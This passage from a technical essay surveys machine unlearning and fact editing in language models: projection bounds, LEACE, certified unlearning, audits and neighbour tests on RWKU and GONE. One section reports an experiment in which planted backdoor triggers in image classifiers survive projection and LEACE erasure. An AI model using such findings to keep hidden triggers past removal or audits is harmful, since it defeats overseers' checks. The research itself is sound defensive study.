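The dip at 5,000 edits and the recovery afterwards are odd, and Suresh and Hariharan cannot rule out a fault in the evaluation. For Llama, the 49% here and the zero that Liu and colleagues found may describe the same collapse. A ruined model almost never ranks the right answer first, but in a test that compares only two answers, it ranks the right one higher about half the time. For GPT-J, the two studies' results conflict at 5,000 edits. Their results agree better on Llama's general knowledge, since Suresh and Hariharan also saw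 its MMLU score drop from about 0.6 to near 0.1 by 10,000 edits.

The edited models also wrote incoherent text. Suresh and Hariharan suspected the code's text-generation routine and replaced it, which seemed to fix the unedited models but not the edited ones. They could not determine whether the remaining fault lay in the code or in the edits. The scores that compare the probabilities of two answers still matched those in the original paper, so such scores can look normal even when a model writes incoherent text.

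### When several layers hold the fact

If layer 5 adds $v$ for the birthplace prompt and layer 7 adds another vector that also pushes the output towards "Bergen", cancelling $v$ leaves layer 7's contribution in place. In the tracing experiments of Meng and colleagues, restoring one state recovered less than half of the lost probability on average, which suggests that facts are spread out.

Editors therefore often change several layers. In Llama-3, AlphaEdit usually edits layers 4 to 8. The theorem applies to each of them separately, but beyond the first edited layer the key itself may change. If it changes from $k$ to $k'$, that layer's output changes by

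$$W(k' - k) + APk' .$$

The projector limits only the second term. The first term is the leak from earlier layers after it has passed through the original weights, which may shrink or enlarge it. Unless a prompt's keys lie inside the retain subspace at every edited layer, each of these layers can pass a leak on to the next and add its own.

Yang and colleagues measured how far edits moved the internal states for neighbouring prompts in Olmo-3-7B. Their method clearly caused less movement than AlphaEdit at layer 4, the first edited layer, but the difference was smaller by layer 8. They attribute this to the altered inputs layer 8 receives from earlier layers.

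### Does a changed output change the answer?

A language model scores every possible next word, and the highest-scoring word is its most likely answer. Suppose "Bergen" leads "Oslo" by 5 points. An edit that lowers the score for "Bergen" by 2 and raises the score for "Oslo" by 1 is a real change inside the network, but "Bergen" still leads by 2. If *The Ferry Clerk* leads the next title by only 0.4, a much smaller change can replace it as the top answer.

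*InstantForget* (Yu, 2026) tested this on image classifiers with planted associations. In the main experiment, a ResNet-18 network learned to sort small photographs into ten classes. A tenth of the training images carried a hidden trigger, which taught the network to assign any image containing it to one chosen class. The experiment used four kinds of trigger, with three training runs for each. Before any repair, the triggers worked 99.5% of the time.

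Yu tested projection under conditions that favored it, using 5,000 images, each with and without the trigger, to compute the direction in which the trigger moved the network's final features. Yu then tried removing between 1 and 256 such directions at six strengths and kept the setting that best balanced forgetting and accuracy. In every case, removing a single direction completely worked best.

The prediction leaves the chosen class when

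$$m < \delta_t + \delta_o ,$$

where $m$ is that class's lead over its best rival, $\delta_t$ is the drop in its score after projection and $\delta_o$ is the rise in the best rival's score.

| Trigger | Trigger success after projection | Average of $m - (\delta_t + \delta_o)$ | Predictions that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 13.9% | −0.667 | 85.8% |
| Slight warp of the image | 68.3% | 0.108 | 32.5% |
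| Faint overlaid image | 88.8% | 0.444 | 11.8% |
| Wave pattern | 94.1% | 0.754 | 6.0% |

For all four triggers, projection removed a direction almost parallel to the one the classifier uses to recognise the chosen class, with a cosine of at least 0.93. This was the right direction, but removing it did not overcome the lead.

Over the twelve runs, the quantity in the third column had a correlation of −0.982 with the share of predictions that changed. Such a strong correlation is unsurprising, because the condition is little more than a restatement of what it means for the top answer to change. Still, the condition identifies what to measure. A common alternative, which checks whether a few directions contain most of the trigger's effect, had a correlation of only 0.275 with how badly projection performed.

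In this experiment, only one linear step separates the edited features from the answer. When a language model is edited at layer 6, many nonlinear layers follow the edit, so its effect on the answer is harder to predict. The test shows that projection can remove the right direction and leave the behaviour intact, but not how often this happens with facts.

Later layers can also undo a change. Many models contain normalisation steps, which rescale a vector to a roughly fixed length. In the three-dimensional example, the direct version of Ronchetti's edit weakened the target's output from $v$ to $0.36v$. If a normalisation step directly followed, $v$ and $0.36v$ would come out the same and the edit would have no effect. If an edit cancels an output except for a stray remnant a hundredth as long, normalisation enlarges the remnant a hundredfold.

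Gemma-2 has a normalisation step directly after the feed-forward part. Suresh and Hariharan found that AlphaEdit succeeded on only 45.25% of CounterFact edits in the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma-2. They suspect the normalisation step, although they did not isolate it as the cause, and suggest that it invalidates the assumptions behind the projection. That seems too strong for the exact part of the theorem, because an output that the update leaves unchanged is still the same after normalisation. But the step affects the changes that the update makes, so it could undermine both the removal of the target and the limit on leaks.

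### What linear erasure leaves behind

A different kind of projection aims to remove the information itself. *LEACE* (2023) describes a method that takes a set of internal states, each labeled, for example, "born in Bergen" or "born elsewhere", and makes the smallest linear adjustment, in average squared distance, that gives the two groups the same mean. The paper proves that when the means are equal, no linear classifier can achieve a lower expected loss than a constant guess, for any convex loss, including the usual logistic loss, and that some linear classifier can when the means differ.

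Unlike the bound for key-side updates, this statement is about removal. But the statement covers only linear classifiers, and a network's layers are not linear.

For example, suppose one number $x$ describes each person. For people born in Bergen, $x$ is 1 or −1 equally often, and for everyone else it is 0. Both groups have mean 0, so a linear probe trained with the logistic loss gives everyone the same score. But the absolute value of $x$ separates the groups perfectly, and two units of a feed-forward layer can compute it by adding the positive part of $x$ to the positive part of $-x$. The model's next layer could therefore recover whether someone was born in Bergen, even though no such probe can detect it.

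*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds two problems. LEACE makes the means equal on the data used to fit the adjustment, but they may differ on new data. If an auditor trains a linear probe on the fitting data, chance performance is uninformative because LEACE guarantees it.

Equal means overall can also hide differences within groups. If novelists are more likely than other authors to come from Bergen, for example, a probe trained on all authors might find no trace of Bergen while a probe trained only on novelists finds one. A proof by He and colleagues shows that in such a case no adjustment can remove the linear traces of birthplace both overall and within each profession without also destroying the linear signal for profession. They also tested LEACE on celebrity photographs, using 85 pairs of attributes and four vision models. In every model, the erased attribute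 remained detectable among people who shared the other attribute.

Yu also applied LEACE to the classifiers with planted triggers, to erase the difference between images with and without the trigger. This made the averages of the two groups equal, but the classifiers still put triggered images in the chosen class 99.2% of the time. According to Yu, the erased direction belongs to ordinary members of that class as much as to the trigger, so a minimal edit that preserves the class also preserves the trigger's effect.

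### What the bound can do

Developers who use projection could reply that they meant the bound as a tool for designing updates, not as a complete proof. It is useful for that purpose.

One use of the bound is to prove that a removal has failed. Cancelling the output $v$ takes a change as long as $v$. For the reworded question about Orvik's birthplace, the bound allowed a change of at most $0.75\lVert v \rVert$, so at least a quarter of the output's length had to remain. A developer can compute this from the key and the update without asking the model any questions. But when the bound is large enough to permit removal, it doesn't show whether the fact was removed.

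A developer can also use the bound to rank updates. If two updates cancel the target's output equally well, the developer can compute each update's limits for a list of neighbouring prompts and choose the update with the lower worst case. The bound also shows how much extra coverage raises the limits. Adding the second wording, for example, raised every limit by two thirds. These comparisons concern what could happen, so the update with the higher limit may still do less harm in practice.

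*SeqLoRA* (Parsa, Simsar and colleagues, 2026) makes the most developed case for using bounds in this way. It deals with image generation, where a user teaches a model new concepts one after another, such as a particular pet or a painting style, and each new concept can make the model worse at the earlier ones. The method restricts each concept's weight change to directions perpendicular to those of all previous concepts. Unlike earlier methods that fix the directions at random, it learns them within that restriction.

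They derive a limit on forgetting for the whole nonlinear network, which holds with high probability if the activations meet certain statistical assumptions. The choice of directions affects this limit only through a quantity called residual interference energy. In their simplified version with a single linear layer, this is the part of a concept's average squared input that lies outside the chosen directions, much like the eigenvalues left out of $U$. Directions fitted to the data minimise it, and random ones give a higher value on average.

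The theory therefore implies that the directions should be learned. In experiments with Stable Diffusion on 8 to 101 concepts, the method preserved the identity of individual concepts better than methods that merge separately trained updates. It also mixed up concepts the least when several appeared in one image. These results support learning the directions, but a method can work well even if its bound is far from the actual amount of forgetting. Parsa and colleagues caution that the best directions in the linear version may not be the best for the real network. Their theorem also covers only accidental forgetting, and it sets no minimum on how much the model forgets of a concept that someone wants removed.

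## Can a stronger guarantee reach the facts themselves?

A matrix-level bound compares one layer's output before and after an edit. Certified unlearning compares the whole unlearned model with models that never saw the forget set. Let $A$ be the training procedure, $D$ the training data, $F$ the forget set and $U$ the unlearning method. As He, Yang and Chang (2025) define it in *Beyond Uniform Deletion*, the method is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-certified if, for every set $T$ of possible models,

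$$\Pr[U(A(D), F) \in T] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D \setminus F) \in T] + \delta ,$$

and if the same holds with the unlearned and the retrained model exchanged. The probabilities reflect the chance involved in training and unlearning. The idea comes from differential privacy, a standard for limiting what a published result gives away about any one person's data.

The set $T$ can be any testable property of a model. Suppose it contains the models that answer "Bergen" when asked for Lena Orvik's birthplace, and that 2% of retrained models do so by guessing. The strength of the guarantee depends on $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.00001$, the unlearned model answers "Bergen" with probability at most 2.2%. With $\varepsilon = 5$ and the same $\delta$, the two inequalities together allow a probability as high as 99.3%.

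$T$ could equally contain the models from which "Bergen" can be recovered by asking in Norwegian, by training for another hour, or by probing their internal states. A certificate with a small $\varepsilon$ covers all of these tests and any that haven't been invented yet. A zero update satisfies any subspace bound but would fail certification here, because the original model answers "Bergen" almost every time.

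Some looser definitions allow comparison with any procedure that sees only the retained data. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) points out that a method that ignores its input and always returns the same network can pass such a comparison. The paper therefore also requires that a request to delete nothing leave the model nearly unchanged. Without such a condition, a certificate does not protect Orvik's profession or her debut.

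### Facts that the retained data still supply

A certificate limits the distance to the retrained reference, so it cannot guarantee the removal of facts that the reference also learned. *DUSK* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for this situation. It uses profiles of 120 invented professors, spread across five documents that are each written in a different style. Sixty profiles appear in all five documents, and each document has 12 more that appear nowhere else. Unlearning one document should remove its 12 unique profiles and keep the 60 shared ones. Most of the nine methods tested could remove the document's wording, but they often failed to erase its unique facts without damaging the shared ones.

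When a publisher withdraws an article, the model should keep the facts that other documents also contain. This is the wrong result for Orvik, because even a model with a perfect certificate ($\varepsilon = 0$) would retain the birthplace given in the newspaper interview.

A model can also infer a fact that the retained data never states. In an experiment from *Connecting the Dots* (2024), a model fine-tuned only on distances between an unnamed city and known cities could state that the unnamed city was Paris, without seeing the distances in its prompt or writing out any reasoning. A model might similarly infer that Orvik's home town is Bergen from a travel diary that lists the town's distances to other Norwegian cities.

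*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) argues that retraining can exclude a piece of data that the developer can identify, but not a pattern that the model infers from many other pieces. For example, even if a developer removes every copyrighted image of Spiderman from the training set, the model may still produce pictures that resemble him.

Certified unlearning therefore does not provide a semantic guarantee, which would prove what facts a model can or cannot express, however someone asks for them. For the certification to cover Orvik's birthplace, the developer would have to put every passage that states or implies it into the forget set. The proof takes the forget set as given, so it cannot show that the set is complete.

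### Why the proofs usually need a convex loss

A convex loss is shaped like a bowl. Adding a regularization term, which penalises large weights, gives it exactly one lowest point, and training ends there. The proof then only has to show that the unlearned weights are close to the lowest point of the loss on the retained data.

Suppose a model consists of a single number $w$, fitted by least squares to the values 1, 2, 3 and 10. The best fit is their mean, 4. If someone deletes the 10, retraining gives 2. A Newton step reaches this without retraining. It divides the slope of the retained loss at the old solution by the curvature and subtracts the result:

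$$w' = w^* - H^{-1}\nabla L_R(w^*) .$$

For half the mean squared error, the slope at 4 is 2 and the curvature is 1, so the step lands exactly on 2. For other convex losses, the step leaves an error. Because the regularization keeps the curvature above a known minimum, the slope after the step limits how far away the lowest point can be.

The method then adds random noise to hide the error. In *On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning* (2026), the noise level is the distance bound divided by $\varepsilon$ and multiplied by a factor that depends on $\delta$. For $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.00001$, the noise level is about ten times the distance bound. The total size of the noise also grows with the square root of the number of weights, so it is much harder to tolerate in a large network than in a small regression.

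A neural network's loss has many valleys. Retraining may end in a different valley from the original model, and the slope and curvature at the original model do not show how far away that valley is. The curvature can also be zero or negative in some directions, so the Newton step may be undefined or lead uphill. *A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes a common fix, which adds a constant to the curvature in every direction. This makes the step computable, but the loss still has many valleys.

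A few methods do have proofs for neural networks. Ren and colleagues report that these typically rely on noisy fine-tuning. One, model clipping, keeps the weights within a fixed distance of the origin and adds noise at every step, so that the model's starting point gradually becomes harder to infer. It then fine-tunes on retained data without noise to repair the damage. Bogen and colleagues caution that nearly all approximate methods with proofs come from work on supervised models, such as image classifiers, and do not carry over directly to models that generate text.

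### Turning guesses into a lower bound on ε

*Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026) introduces a way to check such claims from outside. The auditor divides a pool of examples into batches, trains a model on the retained data plus a random half of the batches, and has the method unlearn that half. The auditor then uses only the unlearned model to guess which batches were in the training data. If unlearning worked perfectly, the guesses would be right half the time.

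In the two-batch case, the unlearned model is within $\varepsilon$ of the same reference whichever batch the auditor included, so the two possible outcomes are within $2\varepsilon$ of each other. The auditor can therefore name the right batch at most $e^{2\varepsilon}/(1+e^{2\varepsilon})$ of the time. An auditor who is right 90% of the time over very many runs has shown that $\varepsilon$ is at least $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 9$, or about 1.1. With thousands of batches there are far more possible selections, so a consistently good score gives a much higher lower bound on $\varepsilon$. The published bounds account for luck and hold with 95% confidence.

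To make good guesses, the auditor first trains and unlearns 50 models with known selections. For each example, these runs show how confident a model tends to be in the right label if it once trained on the example and if it never did. The auditor then guesses based on which pattern better fits the new model, and can abstain when unsure.

The highest bound was 142.5, for a Hessian-based method, which takes a Newton-type step and then adds noise. Sarmasarkar and colleagues ran it on a small image classifier with a pool of 4,500 randomly chosen photographs. An $\varepsilon$ of that size allows probabilities to differ by a factor of about $10^{62}$, which is effectively no guarantee. The method's proof assumes a convex loss, but the classifier's loss is not convex. Even without the bound, the classifier's accuracy suggested that unlearning had failed, since it recognised 67% of the forgotten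 images, close to the 69% for retained images and well above the 51% for images it had never seen.

The result depends on the data. When the forgotten and retained photographs came from largely separate classes, the bound for the same method fell to 10, and on Shakespeare's text it was 4.18. Gradient ascent and plain fine-tuning on retained data, which come with no certificate, also did badly on the photographs, with bounds of about 80 or higher.

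These bounds assume $\delta = 0$, whereas the certificates allow a small positive $\delta$, so 142.5 does not formally refute the certificate as written. It is still strong evidence that a proof for convex losses gives no protection on this network.

A low bound is harder to interpret. The audit's bound for model clipping was about zero even when the method's certificate guaranteed only $\varepsilon = 100{,}000$, which is effectively no guarantee. Either the method unlearns far better than its proof shows or the auditor was too weak to detect a failure. The auditor used six batches of 750 images for this method because smaller batches gave no usable signal. By the paper's formula, even perfect guesses in all 100 runs would have given a bound of only about 3.2. The guesses were no better than chance, which is some evidence for the method, but this set-up could not have confirmed or refuted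 a large $\varepsilon$.

### The order of training changes the result

Many unlearning methods for language models have no certificate and are only meant to make the model behave like the retrained reference. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He et al., 2025) shows that local methods, which use only gradients computed on the forget set, cannot achieve this in general. Gradient ascent and NPO are local unless the developer adds a term for retained text.

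The difficulty comes from training in stages, as developers of language models usually do. Yu and colleagues prove their theorem for linear regression with more weights than data points. Two models learn the same two datasets in opposite orders and end up with slightly different weights. Both then unlearn the same $k$ examples, the rows of a matrix $X$, by gradient ascent with step size $\eta$. If $\Delta_0$ is the difference between their weights at the start, the difference after $t$ steps is

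$$\Delta_t = \left(I + \tfrac{2\eta}{k} X^\top X\right)^t \Delta_0 .$$

With one forget example of length 1 and $\eta = 0.05$, the part of the difference along that example grows by 10% per step, so after 50 steps it is 117 times as large. Once the two models' predictions are far enough apart, they cannot both be close to the same reference's predictions.

Gradient ascent on a squared loss diverges if it runs long enough, so the theorem alone might not matter to a developer who stops early. Yu and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on the same four datasets in four different orders. They then unlearned the dataset that had taught the models to refuse unsafe requests. After a single pass over it, the drop in accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, differed by more than 20 percentage points between orders. Models usually unlearned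 the dataset most slowly if they had learned it last. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama, NPO lowered the average log-probability of refusals by 0.68 when the dataset came last and by 2.2 to 3.4 in the other orders.

Retraining also happens in stages, so each order should arguably have its own reference. Two models would then no longer have to match the same reference, but a local method would still have no information about which order produced the model it is applied to. The developer may know the order and could adjust the method accordingly. Yu and colleagues also exclude methods that use retained data, prepare for deletion during training or come with certificates, so their result does not apply to projection methods that sample retained text.

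Radić and colleagues found a related obstacle that does not depend on the order of training. It affects every method that receives only the trained model and the forget set, whether or not the method uses gradients. Suppose training stores the smallest number in a dataset. The datasets {3, 5, 9} and {3, 8, 9} both produce the model "3". If 3 must be deleted, retraining gives 5 for the first dataset and 8 for the second, but the unlearning method receives the same model and forget set in both cases, so it cannot reliably produce the right result.

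They prove that such collisions rule out a small $\varepsilon$ unless the method is allowed to return inaccurate models. For one standard classifier, the hard-margin support vector machine, no finite $\varepsilon$ works for all datasets. A model could avoid the problem by memorising more of its training data, but this is undesirable when the aim is to protect privacy. In their version of the example above, the information the model must store grows roughly in proportion to the number of examples that people may ask to delete. Developers must therefore choose between models that memorise more and unlearning methods that have access to retained data.

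### Proving what an edited model does

A proof can address a model's behaviour directly instead of comparing the model with a retrained one. Dine and Furon (2026), in *Behavioral Guarantees for Proxy Based Unlearning*, take a step towards this by bounding the average distance between a classifier's predictions and the ideal retrained ones, though a bound on the average still allows a large error on any single fact.

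Uddin, Mazumder and Mridha (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Edits*, prove that after an edit, such as switching off a few neurons, one skill is removed and another is intact for every input in a region. A skill counts as removed if the output that signals it never rises above zero. A program called a solver searches for an input that violates the claim, and the claim is proved if the solver establishes that none exists.

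The regions consist of embeddings, the vectors into which a language model turns its input tokens, and all small shifts of those vectors. On a simplified transformer 8 units wide with two attention heads, the proof covered every possible token sequence. The exact solver could not handle an ordinary transformer, so Uddin and colleagues switched to a method that computes guaranteed upper and lower limits on the output. The largest network they certified was 64 units wide, with four heads and two layers. Removal provably held for shifts of up to 0.0091, and the first successful attack needed a shift of 0.03. Replacing one token in this network moves the embedding by at least 2.94, about 324 times the largest proven shift, so a proof for one wording does not extend to another.

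The method might eventually work on larger networks, but it also needs a decidable specification, a rule that lets a computer determine for every input whether the skill is present. The skills in the experiments, such as adding two numbers and taking the remainder, had such a rule. Uddin and colleagues acknowledge that harmful abilities in real models usually do not.

Facts are somewhat easier to specify, but only in narrow forms. The statement "The next word after this prompt is not 'Bergen'" is decidable. A broader statement, such as "The model does not convey where Orvik was born", would have to cover descriptions of the city, hints spread over a paragraph and, depending on what she wants hidden, the word "Norwegian". A developer could prove the narrow statement for a list of prompts and still leave the fact in the model.

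#### Why passing every test is not a proof

Uddin and colleagues also prove that no finite deterministic black-box test can certify removal over a continuous region. A black-box test uses only the model's answers, and a deterministic one makes no random choices.

If a tester checks a network with one input between 0 and 1 at finitely many points, there is always a gap between two of them. Three extra neurons can produce a narrow spike inside that gap and exactly zero everywhere else, so the network keeps the skill there but passes every test. Choosing each question based on earlier answers doesn't help. Given a properly edited model, one can add a spike that avoids every point the tester checks, which leaves the answers and the verdict unchanged. Any such procedure that approves a properly edited model will therefore also approve one that still has the skill.

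In one constructed case, an edit passed all 40,401 tests on a grid, but the solver then found a surviving input. Ordinary training produced the same failure in 3 of 160 networks with four or five inputs, although the surviving regions took up less than 1.5 millionths of the input space.

The theorem does not cover random testing, which can show with some confidence that any surviving pocket is small. It also does not cover tests that inspect the weights, as the solver does. The theorem assumes that inputs vary continuously, but written prompts of limited length are finite in number, so in principle a tester could try them all. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ ten-token prompts, so in practice a test of written prompts also leaves gaps. People who try to get around a model's restrictions search for these gaps deliberately.

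### Keeping facts outside the model

Bogen and colleagues observe that a developer cannot delete information from a model the way one deletes a row from a database. Limited memory language models avoid this problem by keeping facts in a database and learning, during training, to look them up instead of storing them in their weights. Orvik's birthplace would be an entry such as (Lena Orvik, born in, Bergen), and anyone with access to the database can remove it and confirm that it is gone.

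Raeesi and Roed (2026), in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, tested whether a model loses a fact when its database entry is deleted. They deleted each target entry, along with all entries that stated the same fact under other names for the subject or relation, then asked the model for the fact both with and without access to the rest of the database. Over 12,228 such comparisons, the model without database access gave the deleted answer only 0.11% of the time. This low rate across six styles of prompt is good evidence that the model does not state the facts from memory, though further training might still lead it to state some of them.

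With database access, the model still gave the deleted answer in some cases, and how often depended on what else was in the database:

| Database | Correct before deletion | Correct after deletion, lookup on |
|---|---|---|
| Released with the model | about 46% | 0.7% |
| Target facts only, one entry each | about 33% | 3.7% |
| Facts stored under alternative names | about 33% | 6.2% |
| With entries on the same subject but a different answer | about 46% | 7.2% |
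| With paraphrased entries that lead to the same answer | about 33% | 13.6% |

Almost all of these answers came from similar entries that the lookup returned in place of the missing one. For instance, after the entry naming Washington, D.C. as the capital of the United States is deleted, an entry about the seat of the country's government can still supply the answer. The 13.6% also understates the problem, because the model knew only about a third of the answers to begin with, and roughly two in five of those survived deletion.

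Raeesi and Roed built the paraphrased entries to make deletion difficult, and the rate of 0.7% for the released database may be closer to ordinary use. But the paraphrases have the same effect as the interview in Orvik's retain set, because another statement of the fact remains after the developer deletes one. In a database, at least, the developer can log which entries the model retrieved before it answered "Bergen" and delete those too.

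## Did the neighbouring facts survive?

Nobody can yet prove which facts a large language model keeps, so an auditor has to test it with questions. In a neighbour audit, the auditor asks the same questions about neighbouring facts before and after unlearning and compares the answers. For example, if a model has lost Lena Orvik's birthplace, the auditor checks whether it still answers questions about her profession and her debut correctly. The result depends heavily on which facts the auditor picks.

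### Choosing the questions

Facts can be close to each other in several ways. If the target fact is "Lena Orvik was born in Bergen", different rules lead to different questions:

| Rule for choosing neighbours | Example | Damage it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Same subject | What is Lena Orvik's profession? | The model has lost everything about her, or refuses to discuss her |
| Same relation | Where was Henrik Ibsen born? | The model no longer answers questions about birthplaces |
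| Short distance in a knowledge graph | Which country is Bergen in? | The model has lost facts about the city |
| Similar embedding | Which languages do Norwegian novelists write in? | The model has become worse at the whole topic |
| Similar wording | Which style of music was born in New Orleans? | The model stumbles over a phrase from the forget set |

A knowledge graph stores facts as links between things, such as a link from Orvik to Bergen, so an auditor can count the links between two facts. For the embedding rule, a separate model turns each text into a vector, and texts with similar meanings get nearby vectors. *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) applies the wording rule to models that process images as well as text. It transfers patterns from the answers in the forget set, such as step-by-step instructions, to harmless topics.

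The model's own associations are another source of neighbours. In *From Anchors to Supervision*, Li and colleagues ask a model about a target many times, keep the names that recur, and follow associations from those names along paths that avoid the target. With Taylor Swift as the target, this produced a question about an Ed Sheeran album. Li and colleagues use such questions for training, but an auditor could build a test the same way.

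Some candidate questions are too close to the target fact to count as neighbours. The answer to "Which composer was born in the same city as Lena Orvik?" is Edvard Grieg, which reveals that she was born in Bergen. "Is Lena Orvik from Norway?" is a neighbour only if the unlearning request allows the model to keep her country. The auditor has to remove every question whose answer follows from the target or reveals it, because otherwise the audit penalises the model for forgetting the target.

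The auditor should also avoid testing facts that the developer trained the model to retain. *RepSelect* (2026) unlearned ten of RWKU's famous people together and asked 275 neighbour questions about the next ten people on the list, but it also used passages about those next ten as the retained text during training. The questions can show whether that protection worked, but they reveal little about people the training did not protect.

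Finally, the auditor keeps only facts that the model answered correctly before unlearning, since it can't lose a fact it never had. This filter can itself bias the result, because a model that samples its replies gets some questions right by luck and will miss a few of them the next time even if it hasn't changed. The auditor can avoid mistaking these misses for damage by running two rounds of questions before unlearning, one to filter the facts and a fresh one to set the baseline score.

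### Counting lost and gained answers

Suppose 200 neighbour questions pass the filter. In the fresh round, the original model answers 180 correctly. After unlearning, the model answers 170 correctly. The two totals suggest a loss of 10 answers, but more than 10 answers changed:

| | Right after unlearning | Wrong after unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 166 | 14 |
| Wrong before | 4 | 16 |

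The model lost 14 answers and gained 4. The other 182 questions had the same outcome both times, so they carry no information about the direction of the change. If unlearning had no systematic effect on these facts, each of the 18 changes would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain. The exact sign test calculates how often 18 fair coin tosses would come out at least as unevenly as 14 to 4:

$$p = 2 \times \frac{1 + 18 + 153 + 816 + 3060}{2^{18}} \approx 0.03 .$$

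The five numbers on top count the ways in which 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 of the 18 changes could be gains. The factor of 2 covers results equally lopsided in the other direction. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least this lopsided would occur about 3% of the time, which is reasonable evidence that unlearning damaged the neighbouring facts.

An auditor who records only the totals would miss this. A standard test that treats 180 out of 200 and 170 out of 200 as results from two separate sets of questions gives $p \approx 0.13$. The same totals could also come from other combinations of lost and gained correct answers. If the model lost 24 and gained 14, the sign test would give $p \approx 0.14$. If it lost 10 and gained none, the test would give $p \approx 0.002$.

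The estimated net loss is 5 percentage points, with an approximate 95% confidence interval from 1 to 9 points. If a developer promised to lose no more than 3 points, we therefore can't tell whether they kept that promise. A smaller audit that found no significant loss would not prove that the facts survived, because a test with only a handful of questions can miss large losses.

The sign test treats the questions as independent. If all 14 lost answers concern the same novelist, the p-value greatly overstates the evidence for general damage, and the auditor should count people instead of questions. The lost answers are also worth reading, because if one of them is *The Ferry Clerk*, Orvik will probably care more about that than about the overall rate.

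### RWKU's neighbours

Jin and colleagues choose RWKU's neighbours from the pages linked from each target's Wikipedia page. They filter these pages by popularity and have GPT-4 check which ones are closely related to the target without being part of it. GPT-4 then writes questions and fill-in-the-blank sentences from the remaining pages, and Jin and colleagues keep those that Llama-3-8B can answer. When the target is Stephen King, the model should no longer name the author of *The Shining* but should still name the actor who plays Jack Torrance in the film.

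RWKU scores a reply by ROUGE-L recall. This is the length of the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both the reply and the correct answer, divided by the length of the correct answer. If the correct answer is "Jack Nicholson", the reply "Nicholson" scores 0.5 and "It was Jack Nicholson" scores 1. "It was not Jack Nicholson" also scores 1, so a high average does not guarantee that the replies are right. To run the sign test, an auditor needs each reply marked right or wrong.

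The table shows results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct when each method updated all the weights to remove one person at a time. The scores are averages over 100 people. Lower forget scores and higher neighbour scores are better.

| Method | Forget score | Neighbour score | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.6 | 90.7 | 65.7 |
| Gradient ascent | 41.9 | 79.0 | 64.9 |
| Preference training on invented facts | 41.9 | 55.2 | 64.1 |
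| NPO | 26.2 | 72.6 | 64.8 |
| Training to reply "I do not know the answer" | 33.1 | 67.4 | 65.4 |

Preference training teaches the model to prefer made-up descriptions of the person to real ones. It reached the same forget score as gradient ascent, and the two methods' MMLU scores were less than a point apart. But preference training lowered the score on neighbouring facts by 35.5 points, about three times the 11.7-point drop from gradient ascent. The forget score and MMLU alone would make the two methods look about equally good.

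The results also depend on the form of the question. After training to reply "I do not know the answer", the model's score on ordinary questions about neighbours fell from 85.3 to 45.6, while its score on fill-in-the-blank sentences about them fell only from 95.6 to 86.9. The model apparently still had most of these facts but had learned to refuse questions in general. A user who asks a question doesn't get the answer whether the model has lost the fact or is refusing, so an auditor needs both formats to tell which has happened.

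Newer training data has not removed the problem. Li and colleagues ran NPO on RWKU with data generated from the model's own memories, and the forget score fell from 0.678 to 0.330 on a scale from 0 to 1. The neighbour score fell nearly as much, from 0.690 to 0.404. MMLU accuracy fell only from 42.4% to 41.2%.

RWKU fits requests to forget a whole person. No fact about Stephen King himself counts as a neighbour, so refusing to discuss him is correct behaviour under the benchmark. Orvik's request was narrower, and a test that followed RWKU's rule would cover facts about other people and places but not whether the model still knows that she is a novelist.

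### GONE: other facts about the same subject

*GONE* (Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong, 2026) introduces a benchmark that is closer to Orvik's case. Each target is a single fact, and the retained facts are about the same subject. The facts come from two knowledge graphs. Wikidata covers people, places and films, and ConceptNet covers everyday associations such as what a tool is for.

Dahal and colleagues choose retained facts that do not help a model infer the target. If the target is that Einstein won the Nobel Prize, his place of birth can be a retained fact, but no fact about awards can. The object of the retained fact must also be more than three links from the object of the target. DeepSeek-V3 then writes the questions, and the researchers keep those that the models can answer before unlearning.

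The graphs also supply reasoning chains, such as from a film to its director to the director's country, which test whether a model can still reach a removed fact indirectly. The scores below are for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Wikidata facts in question form. Forgetting is one minus the ROUGE-L recall on direct questions about the target, and retention is the ROUGE-L recall on retained facts, so 1 is best in both columns.

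| Method | Forgetting | Retention | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.074 | 0.728 | 0% |
| NPO | 0.635 | 0.938 | 0% |
| Instruction to refuse, added to the prompt | 1.000 | 0.273 | 71.5% |
| AlphaEdit | 0.487 | 0.514 | 22.5% |
| NEDS | 1.000 | 0.698 | 0% |

The model with the added instruction shows why a forget test needs a neighbour audit alongside it. It answers "I don't know", so it never states the target and gets a perfect score for forgetting, but it also refuses questions about the facts it should keep. If a developer made Orvik's model answer "I don't know" to every question about her, the model would pass any test that looks for "Bergen" in its answers but fail an audit that asked what she does for a living.

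AlphaEdit projects its updates but still lost facts it was meant to retain, which can happen because the projector protects only keys that resemble the sampled ones. On Mistral-7B, its retention score fell from 0.653 to 0.369. NEDS, proposed by Dahal and colleagues, combines NPO with training on up to ten similar facts for each target. It blocked reasoning chains most thoroughly in this test, scoring 1.000 on Llama compared with 0.406 for NPO.

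NPO's retention score is unexpectedly well above the original model's. Unlearning is very unlikely to have taught the model new facts about these subjects, and Dahal and colleagues had already selected facts that it knew. Fine-tuning on questions and short answers may have changed how the model phrases its replies, so that more of them match the expected wording. If so, the average of 0.938 could include some lost facts, offset by many improved replies. Checking this would require counting lost and gained answers separately. The benchmark also has only 122 retained questions in this format, so a few answers can shift the average noticeably.

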